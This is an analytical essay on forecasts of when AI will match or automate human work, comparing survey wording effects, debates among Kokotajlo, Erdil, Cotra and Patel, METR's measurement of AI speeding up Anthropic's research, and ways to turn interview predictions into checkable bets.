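In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish on AI, asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined answers reached even odds in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so an AI that can do all the tasks should be able to do all the occupations, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The 69-year gap surprised the people who ran the survey.

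Respondents may have had a sensible distinction in mind. A person can do each part of a nurse's job competently and still be a poor nurse, and Erdil told Patel that putting the movements together is the hard part. One of the researchers behind the Institute's panel defended the distinction more mildly, saying that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations amount to the same thing. Even so, a newspaper could have reported either date as what AI researchers expect, and its readers would not have known that the other existed.

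The form of the answer can have an even larger effect. In a 2023 survey by the Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. People who first saw the odds of events such as a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X", had a median of 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. The Institute's researcher replied that this shows how hard it is to measure very small probabilities, which is a different problem from the phrasing of a question, and that the panel's surveys now include tests of both.

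The wording of a question also caused trouble for the panel in late 2025. The Institute had described three versions of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked which would best match reality. In the slow version, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can plan and book a week's family holiday as well as a good travel agent. A critic objected that this was already close to AGI, and that anyone who expected less had no answer to choose. The researcher replied that the slow version was the "best matching" choice for even slower progress, and that the panel could understand this. The researcher also said some respondents had thought the slow version had already happened. If so, panelists who gave the same answer may have held very different views of what AI can do today.

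A second objection was more serious, and the Institute accepted it. The Institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but it had asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario at the end of 2030. A forecaster might be certain that AI will make middling progress and that 23% of panellists will call it rapid. That forecaster should answer 23%, despite seeing no chance of the dramatic advances in the rapid scenario. Another forecaster might see a 51% chance of progress so dramatic that everybody chooses "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to. It isn't clear whether that person should answer 100%, which is the most likely share, or 51%, which is the average.

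The researcher first defended the percentages as probabilities, saying that the method lets the Institute reward good answers to questions that can't be judged any other way. After more criticism, including from titotal, who had found the fault in the *AI 2027* growth curve, the Institute rewrote the passage in December 2025 to state what it had asked.

The 2026 forecast for AGI avoids this confusion because it gives the probability that most of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. It still depends on what the panellists will be willing to call AGI. Someone who expects the technology in 2040, followed by ten years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050.

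### Compared with an interview

Outsiders took some weeks to correct the panel's mistake, which an interviewer could have avoided by asking a single respondent what "23%" meant. Patel needed only 36 seconds to find out what Erdil meant by 2045. Few methods work better than a follow-up question for finding out what one person is claiming. But an interviewer can't ask hundreds of people one, and a survey at least gives them all the same wording.

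Interviews also leave a lot unsaid. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to analyze guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast, another series of long interviews. They extracted 1,943 conclusions and their premises. For 76% of the conclusions, the argument needed at least one unstated premise. Guests stated about 95% of their forecasts aloud, but only about two-thirds of their causal claims and 60% of their definitions. Listeners to that show therefore usually hear what a guest expects, but often have to guess why, or what the words mean. The missing premises are themselves guesses, since the models filled them in on the assumption that each speaker's argument made sense, although two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

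Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, compared with 37% for arguments about AI's effect on jobs. The disputes about existential risk came down mainly to forecasts and beliefs about causes, with values playing a small part. Rosenberg and colleagues had reached much the same view after eight weeks with 22 people, and Koçak and colleagues argue that their method lets an outsider identify many of the same sources of disagreement without the experts' cooperation. But a transcript can't show how far Yann LeCun, for example, would change his view if one of his premises turned out to be false, unless somebody asked him.

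The collaboration did ask, which is its main advantage over an interview in the search for cruxes. Its weakness is that it looked mostly for events that would happen by 2030. The most useful crux in the timelines debate so far is a question Erdil named in 2023, how far to trust models based on computing power. No test scheduled for 2030 will settle that question, but it is the place to start for understanding why he and Cotra disagreed.

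Neither format has done much to bring experts into agreement. The sceptics in the collaboration worked for a median of 80 hours, about as long as 27 three-hour podcasts, and their forecasts barely changed. It was therefore unrealistic to expect Kokotajlo and Erdil to change each other's minds in one recording. The collaboration may still have been useful, because it gave the Institute moderate evidence against the idea that these people disagreed merely because they hadn't talked enough.

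Formal forecasts are more useful to an outsider deciding whom to trust. Most of the collaboration's questions will have answers in 2030, and a scoring rule can then show which camp predicted dozens of events more accurately. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence, but podcasts seldom produce one that anyone can score. The Institute has left open how much a good record up to 2030 should increase trust in a forecast for 2100. That extrapolation is much shorter for AGI timelines.

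An interview can bring these numbers to more people than will read a long report. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, explained the tournament and the collaboration in a nearly three-hour 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that experts and accurate forecasters might both be wrong, but that published probabilities give people a common starting point for saying how much more or less worried they are, and what they think the others have missed.

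Both groups' forecasts were too late on a prominent test. In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Google's and OpenAI's models reached that standard in July 2025. A median of 2035 allows for an earlier date, so one result can't show that the superforecasters' method is bad. But the Institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader could reasonably adjust the panel's date for AGI to be earlier, but it's unclear how much earlier, because a model can do very well on benchmarks and still be unable to do the jobs in the Institute's definition.

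Asking for a single date may also be a mistake. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's CSET, uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three more. The answer could be one in six if someone asks how confident to be of rolling a star, or four in six if they ask whether a star is possible. The gap reflects ignorance about the die, which a single probability would hide. Similarly, a chip specialist who thinks AGI could arrive at any time between 2030 and 2070 will probably answer 2050 when a survey asks for a median, the same answer as a colleague who is confident of that year. An interviewer can tell them apart by asking how surprised each would be to see AGI in 2032.

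## What changed the minds of people who took part?

Eight weeks of structured argument hardly moved the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration. Ege Erdil has moved much further, but over three years. In November 2023 he gave even odds that AI would be able to do nearly all remote work by the early 2060s. In November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040. In between he argued with Kokotajlo and Cotra in writing, with Barnett and Patel on podcasts, and with Kokotajlo again in a joint debate. Patel changed his forecast faster, mostly over three months in 2026. Both have given some of their reasons, which readers can compare with the record.

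### Three hours of typing

The medians of 4, 13 and 40 years in Habryka's dialogue came from two disagreements. Cotra and Kokotajlo agreed that the first transformative AI would be an agent built from a language model with a lot of tinkering, but they disagreed about how much training and tinkering it would take. Cotra pointed out that the models of 2023 learned poorly from new examples and behaved erratically when given strange or hostile inputs. She didn't think either weakness would stop AI, but she doubted that companies would fix both within four years.

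Habryka suggested that a lot depended on the "compute overhang", meaning how much companies could quickly increase their computing power by spending more on chips that already existed. Cotra expected them to use it up in three or four years. After that, growth would slow because it would depend on new data centres and chip factories. She gave a 25% chance that AI able to replace 99% of remote workers would arrive before then, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. A small disagreement about how much computing power AI needs could therefore lead to a large disagreement about dates, because AI that was not built before the slowdown would arrive much later. Cotra called the gap between 25% and 50% "literally one bit of evidence", and said it was hard to argue about whether a single bit was really there.

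They also argued about Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil wanted to multiply the expected wait, while Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years. He thought people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend. For example, people don't halve the slope of a steady fall in solar power prices to be safe. Kokotajlo said he had already allowed for delay, since he could easily picture AGI in 2025 and had doubled the wait to reach 2027.

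Erdil's median of 40 years came from a very wide distribution. He gave a one-in-three chance of more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of more than 175. When Kokotajlo asked why the last stretch should take 30 years rather than 3 or 300, Erdil said his median reflected the odds at which he would bet, based on intuition.

Cotra then asked Erdil what would change his mind. He said he would probably move substantially towards her view if an AI trained on platform games and puzzle adventures became decent at its first shooting game after an hour of play. Neither of them expected this ability to apply skills in unfamiliar settings, called transfer, to improve greatly within a few years. Erdil saw its absence as a main reason for slow progress. Cotra thought companies could do without it by training AI directly on AI research, giving it an instinct for the work like the one grizzly bears have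 for catching salmon.

At the end, Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage scenario running from early 2024 to late 2026. Each of the three gave a probability of AGI by 2027, first as things stood, then assuming each stage had happened.

| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A bigger model can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
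| 2. It becomes a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A better one plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions treat it as a co-worker, and AI researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. It does basically all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligent AGI exists | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cotra had doubts at every stage of the story, because she thought each one might take more computing power or more tinkering. Most of the change in Erdil's estimate came at the fifth stage. The jump surprised Cotra, and Erdil explained that he had taken the stage to mean AI running the entire laboratory. If AI could only do the research, his estimate would be far below 95% and might not change at all. Three years later, the two men disagreed mainly about how much follows from automating AI research.

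### What had held up by early 2025?

About a year later, the participants and other readers returned to the dialogue in its comments. One reviewer thought the main considerations were all still unresolved, including poor learning from examples and whether clumsy automated researchers could quickly produce something more general. Erdil's picture of a typical future had held up worst. He had written that AI companies might each earn around $30 billion a year in ten years, and that AI might win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in five. The reviewer pointed out that OpenAI had earned $4 billion in 2024 and that AI revenue was roughly tripling each year, a rate that would take OpenAI past $30 billion in 2026. The gold medal came in July 2025, less than two years after the dialogue.

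The same reviewer found Kokotajlo's scenario somewhat too fast for 2024. Kokotajlo replied that it had never been his median prediction and that he had only used it to find out what would surprise people. He clarified this late, but it is consistent with the text. Before writing the scenario, he had offered to describe AGI arriving by "some very soon date" so that the others could say which parts were least likely. His median was still 2027. He later judged that events had reached roughly the fourth stage, a few months late. Erdil had warned at the time that the stages were too vague for anyone to judge whether they had been reached.

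Cotra's timelines had become substantially shorter. Around the time of the dialogue, she had begun funding tests of AI on computer tasks that take an expert between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI to master them in two to three years, but it was on course to do so in 1 to 1.5. However, she had also expected to have an AI assistant that could book her flights before AI could do coding tasks of an hour or more, and she still didn't have one. She told Kokotajlo that if both abilities had arrived, her timelines would have matched his. She also said she now deferred heavily to engineers who worked with the latest models every day, because she seldom used them herself.

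Cotra has since joined METR, and her public disagreements have moved on to a later event, the point when AI could keep itself going if every human died. She and the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued about when this would happen in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen.

### What moved Erdil?

In March 2025, Erdil explained his change of mind in the conversation with Barnett that Epoch AI published. His median estimate for the arrival of AI that could do any job that can in principle be done remotely had fallen from 40 years away to about 30. He had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and about AI companies' revenue, and he said he had learned more from the revenue. He had expected growth to slow as the companies got bigger, but OpenAI had roughly tripled its revenue in 2024 and seemed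 likely to do so again in 2025, to about $12 billion. OpenAI's internal forecast of $100 billion by 2029 no longer looked implausible to him.

Models that reason through mathematics and programming problems impressed many people more than sales figures did, but they did little to change Erdil's mind. Mathematicians earn a tiny share of all wages, and he thought mathematics was one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks. He cared more about whether AI could carry out a simple plan and adapt it when something went wrong. Anthropic's Claude had needed about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, even though its training data included so many walkthroughs that it could probably have given a stuck human the right instructions.

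Erdil supported Moravec's paradox with a comparison from chess. Chess programs needed about five orders of magnitude more computing power, as well as better software, to go from club player to world champion. Human brains differ far less than that, so he inferred that evolution never optimised anyone for chess and that human ability at it varies widely by accident. He would expect machines to have further to go in tasks that nearly everyone does competently, such as handling objects or getting through an ordinary day.

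Barnett reasonably asked Erdil whether, if all the news shortens his timelines, he should expect future news to do the same and make the whole adjustment now. Erdil didn't adopt Barnett's dates. He said he hadn't revised his forecast often enough to show a bias, though he recalled that before studying AI he might have said growth of 30% a year was 200 years away.

Moving Erdil's median from 40 years to 30 need not have taken much evidence. If he had spread the first half of his probability evenly over 40 years, he already gave 37.5% to the first 30. He would have had to move only 12.5 percentage points into those 30 years to make 30 his median.

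Erdil's spoken dates are also less stable than they look. About a month after telling Barnett 30 years (2055), he told Patel 2045 for nearly the same event. Patel's title, "AGI is Still 30 Years Away", fits what Erdil told Barnett better than what he said on Patel's show. That ten-year gap is twice the five years his date later moved between April 2025 and November 2026. The clearest evidence of a real change is therefore his shift from the 2060s to around 2050, which had happened by the spring of 2025, well before the joint debate.

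At Google DeepMind, Erdil may since have seen unpublished results, absorbed his colleagues' expectations, or acquired an interest in the company's success. Any of these could have affected his forecast, but we can't tell from his opening answer in the debate which, if any, did. He explained why his probability was no higher than 10–20% but didn't say what had brought his median forward.

### How far apart were they in each format?

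The table lists the two men's dates side by side. The rows don't form a clean series because the event changes from row to row, and in the last two rows it also differs between the two men.

| When and how | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, written dialogue | About 2027: AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs | About 2063: the same |
| Spring 2025, separate interviews | 2028: the events of *AI 2027* | 2045: "literally everything" people do remotely |
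| November 2026, joint debate | Slightly more likely than not in 2027: AI research fully automated | 2040: full automation |

Kokotajlo's forecast ended close to where it started, but it changed in between. Soon after *AI 2027* came out, he told the columnist Ross Douthat that his guess was now 2028. By the time of his joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor in late 2025, his median for strong AGI was 2030. A year later, he was back to 2027 for automated research. Someone who heard only the first and last conversations would miss these changes and think he had ignored three years of evidence.

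Short-range probabilities allow a fairer comparison than medians. In 2023, Kokotajlo gave AGI by 2027 a 50% chance and Erdil gave it 6%, or odds of 1 to 1 and about 1 to 16. In 2026, again looking about three years ahead, Patel's guests put the chance of a software-only singularity at over 50% and at 10–20%, or odds of at least 1 to 1 and between 1 to 9 and 1 to 4. The gap in odds had shrunk from a factor of about sixteen to perhaps four to nine. The comparison is rough, because AGI could come without a software-only singularity, but it suggests that they did get closer, mostly because Erdil changed his estimate.

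Their account of why they disagreed also became more precise. In 2023 Kokotajlo began by saying he didn't understand Erdil's views "very well at all yet", and Erdil attributed the disagreement to how far he trusted a whole class of models. In 2026 Erdil took only a few sentences to name one mechanism and give both his own probability and Kokotajlo's. In reply, Kokotajlo mostly explained why he found the mechanism likely. He expected weaknesses such as AI's need for large amounts of data to "melt away" once automated researchers were working on them. So Erdil can list things AI does badly without changing Kokotajlo's mind, because Kokotajlo expects those weaknesses and thinks AI will help fix them.

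Kokotajlo had already raised a version of this idea in the typed discussion, when he argued that fast automated engineers could produce a "software singularity" even if the supply of chips grew at its usual rate. The two men took three years to agree that this was the main point on which they differed.

### Patel's change of mind

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers might be a couple of years away, or a couple of months.

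Patel credited two influences over the previous three months: debates with people on and off the podcast, and the progress of AI in fields where answers are easy to check. He thanked three people for working with him on significant parts of the essay, including Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027* who belonged to one of the two camps. Larsen's debate with Erdil came out two weeks after the essay. A listener who followed only the recordings would have missed some of the arguments Patel heard.

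He described the mathematical evidence in most detail. In 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 AI had an Olympiad gold, and in 2026 it began solving open research problems. About a month before the essay, OpenAI announced that a model had taken 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which has a million-dollar prize. Patel had asked Amodei, and later Kokotajlo and Alexander, why such well-read models made no discoveries. He now had hundreds of results that looked like an answer, at least for mathematics.

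Patel needs a further argument to get from mathematics to AI research. He thinks much AI research consists of trying known ideas in new combinations with great persistence, which AI has become good at. His friend Sholto Douglas believes researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier, because others had already published important ingredients. Patel agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that AI shows little sign of asking profound new questions in mathematics, but replies that AI companies need profound questions less than mathematicians do. The companies want a way to train a better model, and they can measure whether it works.

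Patel answered some readers' objections on 24 November. Cindy Wu had argued that choosing what to measure is most of the work, because any single score is easy to game and researchers make a vague goal measurable by building good data and practice tasks. Patel pointed to a model's prediction error on text it has never seen, and to how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. He had also paid for a study with a Princeton student that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and most of the improvement in data came from filtering and from artificial text, which AI researchers produce without help from experts in other fields.

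His example also shows how AI research differs from mathematics, where a computer can often check a finished proof with little computing power. Patel's comparison used chips worth between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000, and was a small study by the standards of a large AI company. If every promising idea needs an experiment like that, automated researchers will soon have to wait for chips, as Erdil argued in 2025.

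Patel still holds the view that made him cautious. He says that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that today's models can't do his video editor's job because they don't learn as people do. But he no longer thinks AI has to learn like a person before it can speed up AI research. He thinks a narrow system that is very good at AI research could make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that the resulting AI would learn well enough to do the rest. Cotra described the same route in 2023 with her grizzly bears. That argument was available to Patel for three years, but he says he changed his mind because of AI's progress in fields like mathematics, along with the debates.

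### Measuring the speed-up inside Anthropic

The first evidence Patel cited was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published eight days before his essay. The assessment is more relevant to the dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo than any evidence from mathematics, because it concerns AI research itself.

METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. The researchers had access to data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, and they interviewed staff. They relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that from October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast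 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 to allow for further uncertainty.

METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up simply by adding computing power for training at a faster rate. If METR was right that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and the contributions are additive, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help and 2 times with it. The bottom of METR's range gives a much smaller effect, with figures of 1.06 and 1.3.

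METR listed reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much more useful the models have become. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast by comparison. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, and it had little confidence in that conclusion.

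Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of the findings but thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

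Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and might have wanted investors to think it was moving fast. But METR concluded that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. A reader outside Anthropic, like Goldman's novice, still has to take an expert's word.

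### Why are there so many different speed-ups?

People quoted several figures besides METR's in 2026, and the larger ones mostly measure something else. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff guessed that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up employees doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

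In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In its own survey that month, METR (2026) found that people typically reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

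Anthropic had also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed the new code was as good as the old. He used standard economic models to infer that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 12 times | Anthropic employees' guesses about their own productivity |
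| 8 times | Code merged per day at Anthropic |
| 3 times | Speed of work, as people reported it in METR's survey |
| More than 2 times | A researcher's effective output, as Kwa inferred it from the code |
| About 2 times | Anthropic's pace of improvement on well-specified tasks |
| 1.4 to 2 times | Value of work, as people reported it in the same survey |

In September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. That figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work went. Even if the 26% took no time, the work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). For it to go twice as fast, AI must also be speeding up work that people lead. Consistent with this, staff told METR that most progress came from people using AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous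 contributions were still a small part of it.

### Who moved after the report, and who didn't?

Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report had shortened many people's timelines but changed his own only slightly, because he had expected something like it. He was surprised that METR was surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher he quotes, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But Anthropic had put its own figure at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier, in the technical report on its Opus 5.5 model.

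Unreleased models explain part of the surprise. As Mowshowitz notes, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. A later company estimate was 1.7 times, and adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9. Two careful people could have disagreed in October simply because one had seen more of the data.

An earlier post is more useful for judging whether someone updates sensibly. Anthropic had suggested that its Mythos model made staff four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a researcher defined this as equal in value to having every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings as well as in coding. The researcher thought a gain that large was very unlikely, but committed in the title to radically shortening their timelines if it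 proved real.

METR's twofold figure does not show whether that condition has been met, because the two numbers measure different things. In 2023 Kokotajlo thought that about half of AI progress came from computing power and half from better algorithms. If so, and if computing power kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2). Researchers would have to become more than three times as productive if a shortage of chips also delayed their experiments.

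### Does the measurement answer the crux?

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether a loop of AI helping to improve AI can continue for many orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed stock of chips. METR measured about one year of acceleration at a company whose stock of chips was growing. METR's result is good evidence that AI has started helping to improve AI, but much weaker evidence about how far the loop will go.

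The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, reduces the question to whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Suppose that, with chips held fixed, the next doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes six months. Each later doubling might take 20% less time than the last if AI improves fast enough, or 25% longer if it doesn't. Ten doublings are about a thousandfold improvement.

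| | Second doubling | Third doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes 20% less time | 4.8 months | 3.8 months | 27 months |
| Each takes 25% more time | 7.5 months | 9.4 months | Nearly 17 years |

In the second case, AI could still be making research much faster than people could alone. An auditor who visited during the first doubling would find a large speed-up in either case. To tell the cases apart, the auditor would need to see several doublings and remove the effect of new chips bought in the meantime.

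Two sets of critics think the second case is more likely. Ramez Naam, who thinks AI can do only short tasks in real work, argued in September that research has diminishing returns and that faster progress would need exponentially more chips and money. He also saw no sign yet that AI was improving faster. He made this last point before most of the evidence from unreleased models was public, and METR's report counts against it but leaves his other points largely intact. In a later post he added that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe, which matters if a company hopes to make up for scarce chips with a million copies of an AI.

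Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but object, according to Smith's summary, that each unit of progress has also cost more in research spending. They fitted an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. METR's result is compatible with theirs, since a company can double its pace while paying more for each unit of progress. Evidence that the pace had doubled at constant cost would weaken their objection.

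### What did the talking contribute?

Erdil credits revenue for changing his mind, Cotra credits tests of AI agents, and Patel credits mathematics along with his debates. By these accounts, data accounted for most of the change. People may prefer to say that facts persuaded them because that sounds better than giving in to a friend. Still, Erdil's largest recorded change happened between conversations, and he could name a figure he had got wrong.

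Erdil gave the $30 billion figure in the dialogue after Kokotajlo invited the others to describe a world in which 2035 passed without AGI. The figure was part of the future Erdil considered typical. Without it, he would have had no prediction to compare with OpenAI's 2024 sales. His memory alone would have been less precise, since in the conversation with Barnett he recalled having said "$30 or $100 billion". Patel's old question about discoveries helped him in a similar way. Because he had said what he found missing, he noticed when it appeared.

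Neither Cotra nor Kokotajlo changed their median timeline during their dialogue. Halfway through, Cotra accepted that they agreed "qualitatively" and disagreed "quantitatively". Kokotajlo later ran the scenario exercise several more times with other people. He reported that they found it valuable but said the discussion helped them less than having to write out their own median future, so in later sessions they mostly just wrote.

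## How can an interview be made to yield claims that can be checked?

Patel spent about 14 minutes of the November 2026 debate asking Kokotajlo and Erdil what they expected in 2027. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence. According to Patel, Erdil expected AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and AI that can control robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

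Listeners can compare these predictions with events within about a year, which is much better than having to wait until the 2040s. But the predictions are vague enough that two honest people could watch the same AI play the same games and disagree about whether Erdil was right.

### Turning a remark into a question

To make the Steam prediction checkable, someone has to specify the system, the games, the time limit, the judge and the deadline.

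"AIs that can beat any video game" could mean one AI that beats them all or a different AI for each game. Building a different AI for each game is much easier, because a company could train on a single game for months. Erdil has long cared about whether AI can apply its skills in unfamiliar settings, so he probably means one AI. The question should therefore require a single model that sees what a player sees and uses the same controls. The model can keep notes, but nobody may write software to help it with a particular game.

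Nobody will test every game on Steam, and some have no ending or need other players. A fair test would draw games at random from the single-player ones that have an ending and came out after the model's training finished, so that its training data can't include a walkthrough. Five games would be too few, because an AI that can beat only 90% of these games would still have a 59% chance of beating all five (0.9⁵). With 30 games and one failure allowed, its chance of passing falls to 18%, while an AI that can beat 98% of them would pass 88% of the time.

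The time limit could be twice what a typical player needs. Without a limit, an AI that wandered for months until it found the exit by chance would count as a success.

The judge should have no stake in the answer and should agree beforehand to do the work. If each game takes a typical player ten hours, there could be 600 hours of recordings, though the judge could skip most of them. The question also needs a rule for what happens if nobody pays for the test. Cancelling the question would be fairer to Erdil than recording a failure.

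Finally, "by next year" could mean the start of 2027 or the end. The later reading gives this question:

> Will a single AI model that exists by 31 December 2027 finish at least 29 of 30 single-player Steam games drawn at random from those released after its training ended? The model must finish each game within twice a typical player's time and without software written for that game, and the named judge must accept the recordings.

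Erdil might reject this version, so it is better to write it during the interview, when he can still object. He would also have to give a probability. Someone who "expects" an event might think it 55% likely or 95% likely, and should lose much more credibility for being wrong in the second case.

The laundry prediction needs similar treatment, and it could be modeled on the terms Barnett and Besiroglu set for a dishwashing robot in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. The robot had to take less than 120% of the average human time, start from natural arrangements of dishes, and make errors in fewer than 1% of full tests. They would not accept a video unless it reported how often the robot malfunctioned. This was wise, because a robot that fails on average once in 100 loads has a 37% chance of getting through 100 loads without a failure (0.99¹⁰⁰). Their plan for settling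 disputes was weaker, because it relied on emailing the lead author of the robotics work to ask whether the robot met the conditions, and that person would have an obvious interest in saying yes.

Even a perfectly worded Steam question would barely help a host learn whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is the better forecaster. Anyone who expects superintelligence in 2027 should also expect AI to be good at video games. Suppose Erdil gave the Steam question 70% and Kokotajlo gave it 80%. If the AI passed, a listener who had trusted them equally should raise the chance that Kokotajlo is the better forecaster only from 50% to 53% (0.80 ÷ 1.50). The host needs questions on which the two guests' probabilities are far apart.

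### How much is one result worth?

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's published forecasts differ most on whether AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, but even learning the answer would leave a listener who now trusts them equally fairly unsure whom to believe. Kokotajlo puts the chance "above 50%", taken here as 55%, and Erdil puts it at 20%. The listener's trust in Kokotajlo would rise from 50% to 73% if the AI arrived (0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.20)), and trust in Erdil would rise to 64% if it didn't (0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.45)).

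Asking more questions would give stronger evidence. Suppose Kokotajlo gave each of many separate events a 55% chance and Erdil gave each a 20% chance. Each event that happened would multiply the odds in Kokotajlo's favour by 2.75 (0.55 ÷ 0.20), and each one that didn't would multiply them by about 0.56 (0.45 ÷ 0.80). If Kokotajlo's probabilities are right, an average of 5.5 events in ten should happen, so ten questions would give odds of about 20 to 1 in his favour (2.75^5.5 × 0.5625^4.5 ≈ 20). If Erdil's are right, an average of two in ten should happen, and it would take about 12 questions to reach 20 to 1 in his favour.

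These are averages, and luck still matters. The odds would favour Kokotajlo by 43 to 1 if six of the ten events happened, but by only 9 to 1 if five did.

Real interviews are unlikely to supply 10 or 12 questions this good. Forecasters who are far apart on superintelligence often nearly agree about next year, as Christiano and Yudkowsky found before they settled on the Olympiad. If one forecaster said 30% each time and the other 40%, reaching 20 to 1 would take around 135 questions. The questions also have to be independent. One advance in how AI learns from video could produce both the games player and the laundry robot, and counting them as separate successes would exaggerate the evidence.

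Asking a dozen short questions would take about as long as the 14 minutes Patel spent on 2027. He would learn more by asking both guests for a probability on each question than by asking each guest to volunteer a prediction.

### A bet that its authors conceded early

In April 2022, a writer on LessWrong claimed there was a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000. They named seven milestones:

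- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam
- a training run of more than 10³⁰ calculations, or on hardware worth $1 billion
- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- more than 80% on the hardest programming problems in a test called APPS, counting only the first attempt
- a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad
- the dishwashing robot
- a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

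Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of these happened by the deadline. One person took the bet for the start of 2026, with $500 on each side. Another took it for 2030, risking $1,500 to win $500, which made sense only if he thought his chance of winning was above 75%.

Several readers complained that the bet didn't test the claim it was meant to answer. Someone who saw a 30% chance of danger soon could consistently turn down odds that made sense only to someone who put the chance at 50% or 75% or more. Others pointed out that winning money is little use if the world has ended. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky had already solved that problem in their own bet. Caplan paid in advance, and Yudkowsky has to repay him, plus Caplan's winnings, if the world is still here in 2030.

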